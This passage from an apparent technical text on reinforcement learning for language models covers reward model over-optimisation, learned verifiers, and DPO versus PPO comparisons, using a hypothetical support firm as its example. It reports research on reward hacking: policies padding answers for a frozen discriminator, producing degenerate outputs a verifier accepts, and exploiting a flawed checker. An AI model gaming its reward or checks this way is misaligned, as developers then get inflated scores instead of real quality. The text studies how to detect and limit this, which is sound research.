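The first check is to replay logs that the simulator wasn't trained on. The developer gives the simulator a real history and the next action, then compares its prediction with what happened. Next, the developer runs the simulator on its own predictions for 5, 10 and 20 steps, still using the logged actions, to see how quickly errors build up.

A simulator doesn't have to match the real system in every detail. In Qwen-AgentWorld's test, the contents of a file the agent has written must be exactly right, but a process number only has to look valid. Customers vary too much for exact comparison, so the support firm should compare rates, such as how often real and simulated customers give up or misunderstand an instruction. The held-out logs should include failures, because a simulator fitted only to successful conversations may show every repair succeeding.

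Replay covers only actions that someone took in the past. The second check is therefore to run several versions of the policy in both the simulator and the real environment, and see whether they come out in the same order. Suppose the firm tries four checkpoints on 400 real tickets each:

| Checkpoint | Resolved in simulation | Resolved in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 58% | 54% |
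| 3 | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% |

The simulated results are too high at every checkpoint, but this matters little as long as they rank the checkpoints correctly. At the fourth checkpoint, the simulated result rises again while the real one falls by 12 points. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 3.5 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance, although the rise from 54% to 57% could be. At least some of the checkpoints need to come from training in the simulator, because a policy that has never trained there has had no chance to exploit the simulator's errors.

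When the results diverge, the firm can return to the third checkpoint and shorten the rollouts, starting them from logged conversations and stopping before the simulator becomes unreliable. It can also run a small number of real trials. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tests a few of the proposals its simulator rates highest and adds the real outcomes to the records the simulator uses. This uses real trials efficiently, because overrated proposals would mislead the policy most. If the simulator is wrong even one step ahead, shorter rollouts won't help, and the firm would do better to train on single replies or on the log.

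## How a policy exploits a frozen reward model, and what limits it

The support firm's simulator overrated the fourth checkpoint, whose real results had fallen. A reward model has errors too, so even without a simulator, a policy's score can rise while its replies get worse.

PPO moves the policy away from replies like those the agents wrote, on which the reward model is most accurate, and towards replies whose scores nobody has checked. Errors in these scores make bad replies more common when they score too high and good replies less common when they score too low. This requires no understanding of the reward model, only sampling many replies and reinforcing the high-scoring ones.

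Suppose one in 10,000 replies from the starting policy has an odd feature that adds 3 to its score without helping the customer. If all other replies score the same, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective sends such replies this often:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Replies with the odd feature |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 69% |

A test before training could miss the problem. If the firm scored 5,000 replies from the starting policy, there would be a 61% chance that none had the feature.

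More labels on the starting policy's outputs may not help either. A reward model usually can't represent the true reward exactly, so the best fit for those outputs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this mismatch can remain even with unlimited labels of this kind.

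### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because people must judge outputs throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO, without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

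The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, this curve fitted the gain well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at $d=e$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain returns to zero at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta=2$, a KL divergence of about 55.

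| KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 0.82 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

On this curve, stopping too early is much safer than stopping too late. Stopping at a KL divergence of 4 loses 4% of the best possible gain, while continuing to 30 loses 40%.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the share of the gain that is real equals

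$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall, and most of the $\beta$ term, to the proxy failing on outputs unlike its training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

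Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but training for four passes over the same data didn't.

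The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This may not hold for current models, since they tested only two sizes of GPT-3. They also warned that the curve might no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### What later work confirmed and changed

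Over-optimisation also occurs when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Win rates again followed Gao and colleagues' formula, which had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats over-optimisation as a general weakness of training on a proxy.

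Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain is at most

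$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training can't extract more from the labels. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3. If every response were relevant to every prompt ($p=1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the maximum gain by 37%.

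The proof depends on the number of different responses in the data, which is at most $2M$ for $M$ comparisons, so it also covers single labelled outputs, with $M$ in place of $2M$. With 50,000 replies, the support firm could justify a KL divergence of at most 11, and much less if most replies suit only one kind of ticket.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the best gain from choosing among up to 8,192 responses. With noise-free labels, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this gain. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ itself fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

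Best-of-n experiments don't train a policy, which limits how far their results apply to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain in reward, so a KL limit from a best-of-n experiment may be too strict for PPO.

The proof also explains only why the true reward stops rising. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, so optimizing that proxy further never lowers the true reward on average. The true reward can fall only if the reward model is wrong about some outputs, not just uncertain about them.

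### A reward the developer can read

Most reward models are large neural networks, which makes it hard to find out what a policy is exploiting. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal's method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), uses eight named features of an answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model, five measure how much the answer is about each automatically discovered topic, and the last is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the log of the discriminator's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration.

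The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers with SFT, then with GRPO against the discriminators. They froze the discriminators after the initial fit in one run and refitted them for each batch in the other, with half the weight on recent policy outputs and matching demonstrations.

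| After SFT and GRPO | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length at the end of training | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC on held-out demonstrations and policy answers | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

With the frozen reward, the policy's mean answer length started at 574 tokens and ended at nearly three times the demonstrations' average of 532. The discriminator scored a demonstration above a policy answer less than 8% of the time (AUC 0.076), so it usually rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. SFT alone had a win rate of 79.0%, and training on the frozen reward undid much of what SFT had achieved.

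The cause was visible in the discriminator's weights. For the adult audience, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds through the length and squared-length terms, before any interactions with other features.

After SFT, the discriminator could barely tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations (the refitted run began with an AUC of 0.52), so it had little to learn from. Its weights on length probably reflected small accidental differences, which training then magnified. Without SFT, the frozen reward caused no such growth in length, and the gap between freezing (67.0%) and refitting (72.1%) was smaller.

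The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.01. Raising the predicted probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 adds 0.69 to the reward, which is enough to offset the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 69.

Removing length from the features solved the problem almost as well. Without length, the policy trained after SFT won 83.7% of the time with a frozen reward and 84.6% with a refitted one. Refitting mattered much more when the reward contained something easy to exploit. But removing a feature works only if the developer has identified the right one, and the policy can't learn how long its answers should be from a reward that ignores length.

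Wiliński and colleagues also compared PARED with simpler methods. Their DPO runs used the demonstrations as preferred answers and saved policy outputs as rejected ones. For another baseline, they ran GRPO without the discriminator, using the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward. The table gives win rates against the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
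|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| GRPO on the average of two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED, refitted | 72.1% | 85.8% |

SFT was the best way to use the demonstrations from the original model, and refitted PARED was the best addition to SFT. Its lead over DPO was small, and the 95% intervals overlapped slightly (83.0% to 88.2% for refitted PARED, 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). With only 500 demonstrations, adding PARED raised SFT's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

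The ranking changed with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. After SFT, PARED reached 61.8% and DPO 54.2%, but the handwritten reward, which averages the two scores, reached 75.9%. Refitting the reward model prevented one clear failure, but a reward learned from demonstrations won't necessarily beat a simple handwritten one.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

A learned reward can fail even when it has the correct answer to compare with. In mathematics, programs usually check final answers using fixed rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99% of the answers these programs accept are right. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because of differences in notation, and they rejected a larger share when a stronger model wrote the solutions.

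To recover those answers, they added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as a second verifier. If the rules rejected an answer, this model compared it with the reference answer and could accept it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way using GRPO. It averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

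Fine-tuning the verifier then made it a better reward model by ordinary standards. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but GPT-4o's judgements of the same policy showed no such rise. The policy had learned to produce degenerate outputs that the verifier marked as correct. True performance then fell and training collapsed. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone. On a second set of mathematics problems, using the fine-tuned verifier lowered the result from 58.7 to 55.5.

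The original verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's judgements throughout, but when Huang and colleagues deliberately tested it with bad answers, it accepted between 5% and 26% of them, depending on the type. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover these flaws. A stronger policy might exploit a verifier that worked well for a weaker policy.

A discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly, did better than the two generative verifiers above, which wrote out their reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a discriminative verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and there was no collapse.

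They think written reasoning gives an answer more opportunities to influence the verdict. The discriminative verifier was also larger and more accurate, with a recall of 0.78, which might have made it safer, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Another generative verifier had a recall of 0.86 and still accepted up to 28.5% of one type of bad answer, compared with at most 1.1% for the discriminative one on the main types tested.

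Reward models that reason in text were good at finding faulty steps in solutions, but these results make them a less certain choice for training. A developer who wants to train with one should first test whether it gives high scores to bad outputs, since a held-out set of ordinary answers won't include such outputs.

### Leaving the reward model out

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided the problem on reasoning tasks by training its reasoning model R1 with rule-based rewards for mathematics and coding. In its 2025 report, DeepSeek wrote that it didn't use neural reward models for these tasks because they may be open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them uses extra compute and complicates the pipeline. It still used learned reward models later in training to make R1's general answers more helpful and less harmful.

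Later developers mostly followed this approach for mathematics, where Huang and colleagues describe rule-based checkers as dominant. DeepSeek kept a similar division in V3.2, released in December 2025, using rules to score reasoning and agent tasks and a language model with written criteria to score general ones. The choice depends on whether a reliable check exists. The support firm has no program that can check whether a new reply would resolve a ticket, so it has to limit exploitation of the reward model in other ways.

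### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true reward falls. This takes almost no extra compute, but the developer needs a measure of quality that the policy hasn't trained on, such as real outcomes for some of its replies. With a reward fitted to demonstrations, the developer can also track how often held-out demonstrations outscore the policy's answers. In the frozen PARED run, this rate, the AUC, fell far below 0.5, which gave a clear warning without requiring new labels.

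A KL penalty may have little more effect than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy converge sooner. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits each update, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did. They couldn't explain why.

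Replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety worked much worse. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained summarisation models using RLOO with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. Models of all three sizes over-optimised at a learning rate where KL-penalised training was stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat SFT even at a twentieth of that rate. They ran each setting only once, but the result is consistent with reward model exploitation, because a policy can produce many different outputs that the reward model was not trained to score.

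### Using several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random seeds. The policy's reward can be the lowest of their scores. If three models score an odd reply 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4, the policy gets only 0.4, so a mistake raises the reward only if every model makes it. MOPO similarly penalizes actions where its learned simulators disagree.

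Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which limits how much an ensemble helps. If all three models have learned that longer replies are better, they might score a padded reply 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, and taking the minimum barely helps. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble of three also takes three times as much compute to score each rollout.

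### Combining rules with a learned score

Huang and colleagues rewarded the policy if either the rules or the verifier accepted its answer. This rescues correct answers that the rules miss, but it doesn't protect the verifier from exploitation, because every degenerate answer fails the rules and still goes to the verifier.

Requiring both the learned model and the rules to accept an output reverses the trade-off. The policy then gains nothing by exploiting the learned model unless its output also passes the rules, but correct answers that the rules reject get no reward. The combined reward in the SWE-RM experiments was a milder version of this, since the learned score could never raise a failing attempt's reward above a passing one's.

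### Refitting without new labels

The most direct remedy is to collect labels on the policy's new outputs and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

In the earlier example, the gain had fallen to zero at a KL divergence of 55. Splitting the same distance into two stages would give a gain of 2.56, nearly twice the best result from one stage. Gao and colleagues didn't test this formula, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

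Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit from the original labels. They refit the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy $\pi$ would be more likely to produce than the starting policy $\pi_1$:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Off-policy corrected reward modelling alternates between refitting the reward model and running PPO. At each stage, it also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. When refitting, it weights each preference pair by the product of two ratios, one for each output. Each ratio is the current policy's probability of producing the output divided by the probability under the policy that generated the data. If the current policy is twice as likely to produce the preferred output and three times as likely to produce the other, the pair counts six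 times. For a record with one output and a pass or fail label, the weight would be a single ratio.

The tests used reward models fitted to preference labels. A larger reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers after three stages.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
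| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat PPO in all four comparisons, but the weights may not be the main reason. Ratios of text probabilities vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair with a raw weight of $e^{50}$ then counts only 5% more than one with a weight of 1, and a further adjustment narrows the gap again. In a separate experiment, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Each figure comes from one run.

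The support firm also couldn't compute the weights exactly, because they depend on the probability that a human agent would write each logged reply, which nobody knows. A language model trained on the archive could estimate it, with some error. Reweighting can't add examples that the archive lacks, such as replies with invented order numbers.

### Training the critic alongside the policy

When the task data are demonstrations, the reward model can be refitted on the policy's latest outputs without new labels. PARED does this with a small regression. RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the method in *Escaping the Verifier*, trains a critic that reasons in text. The same language model serves as both policy and critic. It answers a question as the policy, and as the critic it is given that answer and an expert's and has to identify the expert's.

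Training was unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, such a critic can only guess, and the reward becomes noise. RARO's critic instead compares each policy answer with an expert answer and can declare a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for a tie. If a tie is worth 0.6, the critic does best to declare one whenever it is less than 60% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy also gets a fixed reward for a tie, so equally good answers receive a steady reward instead of a random one. Training also keeps including answers from earlier policies so that the critic doesn't forget how to recognize the tricks they used.

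RARO beat the best methods without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic game, 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in win rate on poetry. On the arithmetic game, it nearly matched training with a real answer checker. It requires considerable resources, because the critic has to write out its reasoning for every rollout and every training question needs an expert answer.

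*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a refitted discriminator with an answer checker in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). An output that fails the check gets a reward of zero, and one that passes gets the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it.

On a number game with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone led the policy to exploit the flaw. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation, because outputs that fool the checker rarely look like human solutions. On a bug-fixing task with sound tests, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept fixes about as small as human ones. Training on test results alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs.

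A policy can increase its average reward by giving up some accuracy for closer resemblance to human work, even though only correct outputs receive any reward. Damani and colleagues describe resemblance as secondary to correctness for that reason, which is true of single outputs. But the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of the passing outputs. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.2 has an average reward of 0.12, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.5 has an average reward of 0.25.

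The discriminator can also rely on superficial differences. Wiliński and colleagues report that in VARL's story-writing experiments, discriminators that read the full stories exploited length and made training unstable. Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator short descriptions of the stories instead, which made training more stable. As with PARED's eight features, the developer still has to decide which properties of the demonstrations the policy should copy.

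## Choosing between task data and preference labels

Limiting how much the policy exploits the reward model takes compute, extra labels or both. If the support firm's reward model learns only from the archive, the firm could avoid this work by training the policy directly on the archive, using SFT for demonstrations or DPO for pairs, so it needs a reason to fit a reward model.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

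Information theory seems to rule out any benefit. Let $T$ stand for what people really want and $D$ for the dataset. The developer fits the reward model $\hat r$ to $D$ and then trains the policy $\hat\pi$ on $\hat r$. Each step learns about $T$ only through the one before, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(T;\hat\pi)\;\le\; I(T;\hat r)\;\le\; I(T;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Sampling rollouts doesn't add anything about $T$, because their only labels come from $\hat r$.

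Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that for preference pairs the two routes can even end at exactly the same policy. Suppose the reward model can represent only rewards of the form $s_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is a policy the developer could train. DPO searches these functions for the one that best fits the pairs and returns its policy, $\hat\pi$. Fitting the reward model means minimising the same loss over the same functions, so the learned reward is $s_{\hat\pi}$. The optimal policy for that reward is

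$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s_{\hat\pi}/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\hat\pi$$

Perfect reinforcement learning would only recover the policy that DPO already produces. Similarly, for demonstrations, SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected gradient as SFT, because the only extra term is the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the policy's own samples, and that average is always zero.

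In practice, adding a reward model often helps. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, training an offline and an online policy with DPO so that the optimiser couldn't explain the result. They trained the offline policy directly on the preference pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO with the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever fraction of the preference data they used. The online step also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new labels.

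Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing a route requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, the reward model can learn a good one from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies.

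Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gain. Sampling summaries for almost three times as many posts barely helped, so the gain doesn't come from the number of samples. Ordinary reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs than the reward implied by a DPO policy, even though both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as policy-sized ones at picking the best summary, which suggests judging summaries is fairly simple.

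If the explanation is right, the gain should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. The gain nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, where the online step added about 1 point at best. It disappeared completely when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model that had memorised the human summaries well enough to judge by ROUGE-L could also write them out.

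Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out others. Two-word summaries give a reward model few differences to score, and a reward model that isn't given the human summary may score too inaccurately to help. All of these experiments used summarisation. For the support firm, recognising a reply that fixes the fault is probably easier than finding the fault, so a reward model has a reasonable chance of helping. The advantage should shrink as the archive grows because, given enough examples, the policy would learn directly from them.

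### PPO against DPO

The choice of labels is separate from the choice of optimiser. If a firm compares PPO on click data with DPO on annotators' rankings, it changes both and can't tell which change caused any difference in the results.

Most published comparisons change the optimiser and use preference labels throughout. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares offline and online versions of IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs, while the online version trained on the policy's latest outputs, ranked by a model fitted to the same pairs.

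Both versions over-optimised on all four datasets, but the online version peaked higher on each, with the largest leads on summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so better tuning of the online version doesn't explain its lead. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers.

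Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example of what can go wrong offline. The reference model produces replies A and B half the time each and never produces C. The only pair in the data prefers A to B. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b=0$, even if the policy writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. With PPO, the KL penalty rules out C. Real language models give every reply some probability, so the penalty never rules out a reply completely, but DPO can still raise the probability of replies that nobody has compared.

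The table shows results on safety and programming. Iterative DPO trains on new samples from the policy instead of a fixed set of pairs.

| Test | SFT | DPO | DPO on new samples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, 7B model | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, 34B model | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
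| CodeContest, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's safe answers were also more helpful than those from either version of DPO. PPO's lead was smaller on general dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred its answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

The programming results are weak evidence for fitted reward models because PPO didn't use one. Its rewards came from running tests on the policy's own programs throughout training, while DPO on APPS learned from five sampled programs per problem. PPO therefore had accurate labels for its latest outputs, which a reward model fitted to old test results might score wrongly.

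PPO was also easy to get wrong. With batches of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as SFT. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The same changes made little difference on dialogue.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the most even comparison of the two methods. Both started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, which averaged 56.8 across the paper's benchmarks, and trained on the same preference pairs.

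| Dataset | Who or what judged the outputs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Forum users, by voting | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model, scoring several qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of dataset mattered far more, with 6.3 points between the best and worst under either optimiser.

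Newer results are mixed. PPO beat DPO in three of the four comparisons by Ackermann and colleagues, but CollabLLM's results varied by task, and DPO came close to PARED when both started from SFT. Zeng and colleagues still favour reinforcement learning in their October 2026 review, but the PPO and DPO win rates they cite come from Xu and colleagues. Overall, the evidence suggests that training on the policy's own recent outputs matters more than using PPO's loss.

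### What each method costs to run

| Method | Models in use | Generates outputs during training | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | No | Demonstrations |
| DPO | Policy, reference | No | Pairs for the same input |
| Online DPO, RLOO or GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | Yes, at least two per input | Data for the reward model, plus inputs |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | Yes | Data for the reward model, plus inputs |

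A strong argument for DPO is that a small team can try several datasets and values of $\beta$ in the time it takes to get one PPO run working. Since the dataset usually matters more than the optimiser, this may be a better use of the team's compute. Before spending compute on rollouts, the team can also use DPO to set a baseline that PPO has to beat.

A larger reward model increases the compute PPO needs and may not help much. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

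### What the labels can capture

Preference labels can cover qualities that outcomes don't measure, such as tact, humour or whether an explanation is pleasant to read. Annotators can also reject a dangerous answer before anyone acts on it, whereas a log contains the harm only if it has already happened. Preference labels are also easier to keep up to date as the policy changes.

The strongest argument for task data is that its labels record what happened. An annotator comparing two support replies can tell which sounds more competent but may not know which would fix the router. Task data can also be far more plentiful than preference labels. Meta's advertising team had about 7 million pairs, which would be very expensive to buy from annotators.

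Training on preference labels can also reinforce the wrong behavior. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model by DPO on newer Chatbot Arena data, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. They suggest that the volunteers who voted generally preferred more toxic answers. PPO against a reward model that predicted those votes accurately could still have produced an unsafe policy.

People's preferences may also fail to fit on a single scale. In an example from the review by Zeng and colleagues, three people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

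- C, then A, then B
- B, then C, then A
- A, then B, then C

Suppose three labelers compare replies A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No Bradley-Terry model can fit these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Success rates can't form such a cycle. If the three replies resolve 60%, 50% and 40% of the same kind of ticket, their order is clear. But that order ignores everything about a reply except whether it resolves the ticket.

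Whether task data or preference labels are cheaper depends on where the task data comes from. Writing a demonstration usually takes longer than choosing between two outputs, so new demonstrations tend to cost more than comparisons. Logs are nearly free if the firm would have kept them anyway, but each record can be very noisy. For example, detecting a difference between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 124,000 views of each text.

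Collecting task data on a model's own outputs also means showing them to real users. Chen, Ren and colleagues did this for product titles at Alibaba in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025). They generated five new titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic, with a parallel test of the same size. The new titles had a click-through rate 0.46% lower than the human-written ones, so collecting the labels slightly reduced clicks.

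### Do task labels train a better policy?

A fair test would collect both kinds of label for the same outputs and train one policy for each kind, using the same optimiser. None of the comparisons here does all of this.

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO on both sides of their comparison, but their classifier was trained on a different kind of text. Self-Rewarding PPO and the preference-trained method it was compared with differed in training data and number of passes. *Inverse-RLignment* made its comparison by choosing among samples instead of training a policy.

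Ivison and colleagues came closer by comparing datasets with the same starting model and optimiser, and cutting the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each. Policies trained with PPO scored 57.3 using forum votes and 57.9 using annotators' choices. The 0.6-point difference slightly favours the annotators, but it could easily come from the different questions and answers in the datasets. Votes are also an unusual kind of log, because the voters were judging quality.

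Two reward models in the Zeng review allow another rough comparison, since both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one fitted to demonstrations averaged 69.8% on RewardBench and scored 48.9% on the safety questions, while the one fitted to preference pairs averaged 71.2% and scored 63.7% on safety. The datasets also differed in size and subject, so the type of data may not explain the whole gap.

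These results suggest that demonstrations alone are a poor source of labels for safety, but they don't establish whether task data or preference labels are better in general.

### Turning clicks into preference pairs

Task data can also train a policy without a reward model. Chen and colleagues considered click feedback too delayed and noisy for fitting a reward model, so they used it to train with DPO instead. Whenever a generated title got a higher click rate than the human-written title for the same product, they paired the two, with the generated title as the preferred output. This produced 500,000 pairs.

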